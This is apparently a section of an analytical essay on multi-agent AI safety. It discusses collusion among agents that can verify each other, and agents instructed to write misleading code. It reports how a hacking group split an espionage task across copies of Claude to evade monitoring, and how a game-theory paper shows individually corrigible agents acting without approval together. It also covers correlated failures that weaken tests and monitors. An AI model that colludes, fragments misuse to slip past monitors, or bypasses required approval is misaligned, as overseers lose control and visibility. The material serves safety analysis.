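Partial information can still help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received blurred information about each other, and measured how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity this information removed. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure of facing a suitable opponent. When the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. Programs that cooperated only when certain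 of their opponent needed complete information to do so.

Real agents are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. The results also suggest a danger, because agents that can verify each other's conduct can enforce a cartel as easily as a safety rule. To guard against collusion, Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers control how much agents can learn about one another. An operator may therefore want to let people see how the agents work without giving the agents the same view of each other.

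### Language models as readers

Language models can judge what a program does without proving it, but they make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was evidently following the logic. Newer models would probably do better, but these programs came from a public research library, and an adversary could write code specifically to mislead the model.

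In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's program from the previous round. Some were instructed to deceive and wrote code meant to mislead, but the open code limited their gains, and they did not do much better than their opponents. But when the researchers simulated longer competition in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of deceptive agents could be as stable as a cooperative one.

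Glass used plain English instead of code. Each of the nine strategies was a short document. One, for example, shared money only with strategies that would share with it. A language model read both documents in a pairing and decided whether the first strategy would share with the second. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78, and the disputed cases were borderline. Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can recognise the same rule in different words.

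Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, though. When the strategy above met itself, both sharing and refusing were consistent with the text, and the judge happened to choose sharing. More importantly, the judge carried out whatever it took the document to mean, so no strategy could promise to share and then keep the money, whereas an agent can publish a policy and then break it.

Models may also cooperate on much weaker evidence. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 percent, in 70 percent of samples,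 but never at 100 percent. These rates come from only ten samples per score.

Cooperating with a near-copy makes some sense, since whatever one agent decides, the other will probably decide too. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Models that judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning also tended to rate it as very similar to their own. An agent could probably get some of these models to cooperate just by claiming to be like them.

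### Agents that defer alone but not together

Developers can also test how an agent behaves, but testing agents one at a time misses failures that appear only in groups. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that had Claude break an espionage campaign into pieces, which other copies of Claude then carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the attack because each piece looked harmless by itself.

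Groups of agents can fail even if nobody is trying to misuse them. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible together.

They start with one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how valuable the action would be. Its estimate has a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$ and follows a normal distribution. The person knows the true value but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes more of them the larger $\beta$ is. Waiting lets the agent benefit from the person's knowledge but exposes it to the person's mistakes. It prefers to wait if

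$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent that is very unsure therefore defers, while one that is confident enough goes ahead or switches itself off.

In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same manager. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1 in both cases. With $\beta$ also 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent would narrowly prefer to wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, the firm puts 40 percent of its budget into the first and 60 percent into the second. The table shows what agent 1 and agent 2, in that order, expect the firm to gain.

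| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, Agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without approval. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Neither now has a reason to go back to waiting, although both expect a worse result than if both had waited.

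To see why deference breaks down, suppose campaign 2 is already running. Launching campaign 1 then moves 40 percent of the budget, which changes the firm's result by

$$(0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects this change to be worth about 0.38. Its variance is only 0.32, which lowers the threshold for waiting to 0.16. Agent 1 is now confident enough to act without the manager.

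The problem would disappear if the campaigns' values simply added up, because launching campaign 1 would then be worth $u_1$ whatever agent 2 did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in such cases agents that are corrigible alone remain so together. A small departure from additivity can break this. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, the value of launching a campaign expected to yield 0.4 on its own would rise to 0.55, above the threshold.

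An earlier version of the paper has an example in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it shows a different kind of failure from the advertising example. Each system does better by waiting if the other waits, so it acts only if it expects the other to act, and a credible promise to wait could help. In the advertising example, a promise from agent 2 would not be enough, because agent 1 prefers to act even if agent 2 waits.

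The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common among language models. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents maximise expected value, know each other's beliefs, choose at the same time and can't communicate. The agents also share one overseer and can override the off switch. A permission check that stopped them from launching a campaign without approval would remove the option of acting alone. The result is therefore a good reason to enforce approval in software as well as train agents to seek it.

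### Thirty agents, one branch name

Test results may also be weaker evidence than they appear, because agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. When 30 of Anthropic's agents came online at once to build a game, 18 of them gave a code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents in several runs of a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

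The 18 matching names mean that at least 35 percent of all possible pairs of agents made the same choice:

$$\frac{18 \times 17}{30 \times 29} \approx 0.35$$

Choosing a name is not breaking a rule, and agents may well be less alike in other decisions. But suppose that their rule-breaking had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.35. The number of independent agents that would provide as much information as $n$ correlated ones is

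$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 30 agents, that is about 2.7, so a tester who watched all 30 behave well would learn about as much as from watching three unrelated agents.

Correlation also changes how many agents fail at once. If each of 100 agents breaks a rule on 2 percent of days and they fail independently, about two fail on a typical day, and colleagues can probably cope. If they always fail together, none fail on 98 percent of days and all 100 fail on the rest. The average is the same, but a short test would probably miss the correlated failures.

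Monitors can have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of violations will both miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same violations as the first. Anderson therefore recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

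### What 118 truces can show

The experiment with three coding agents on one server is a useful example of how far a good test result can go. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, or about 118, which leaves two failures. The observed failure rate is 1.7 percent, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which two or fewer failures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

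$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{120}{k}p^k(1-p)^{120-k} = 0.025$$

This gives a $p$ of about 5.9 percent, and the same method gives a lower end of about 0.2 percent. The results are therefore compatible with anything from 2 to 59 failures in 1,000 such conflicts.

An agent that passes every test may still break the rule sometimes. If it passes all of $n$ independent tests, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 conflicts would take about 3,000 passes in a row.

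The interval also applies only to conflicts similar to the tested one, not to conflicts between agents from different developers or disputes over money. Because the three agents in each run took part in the same truce, the 360 agent results are not independent.

The formula for correlated agents also applies to repeated runs of one scenario. Suppose a tester wants to know how a model handles conflicts in general, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Then 120 runs of one scenario are worth about 2 independent trials, 12 scenarios run ten times each are worth about 22, and 60 scenarios run twice each are worth 80. The 0.5 is invented, but with any substantial correlation, the tester learns more from new scenarios than from repeating an old one.
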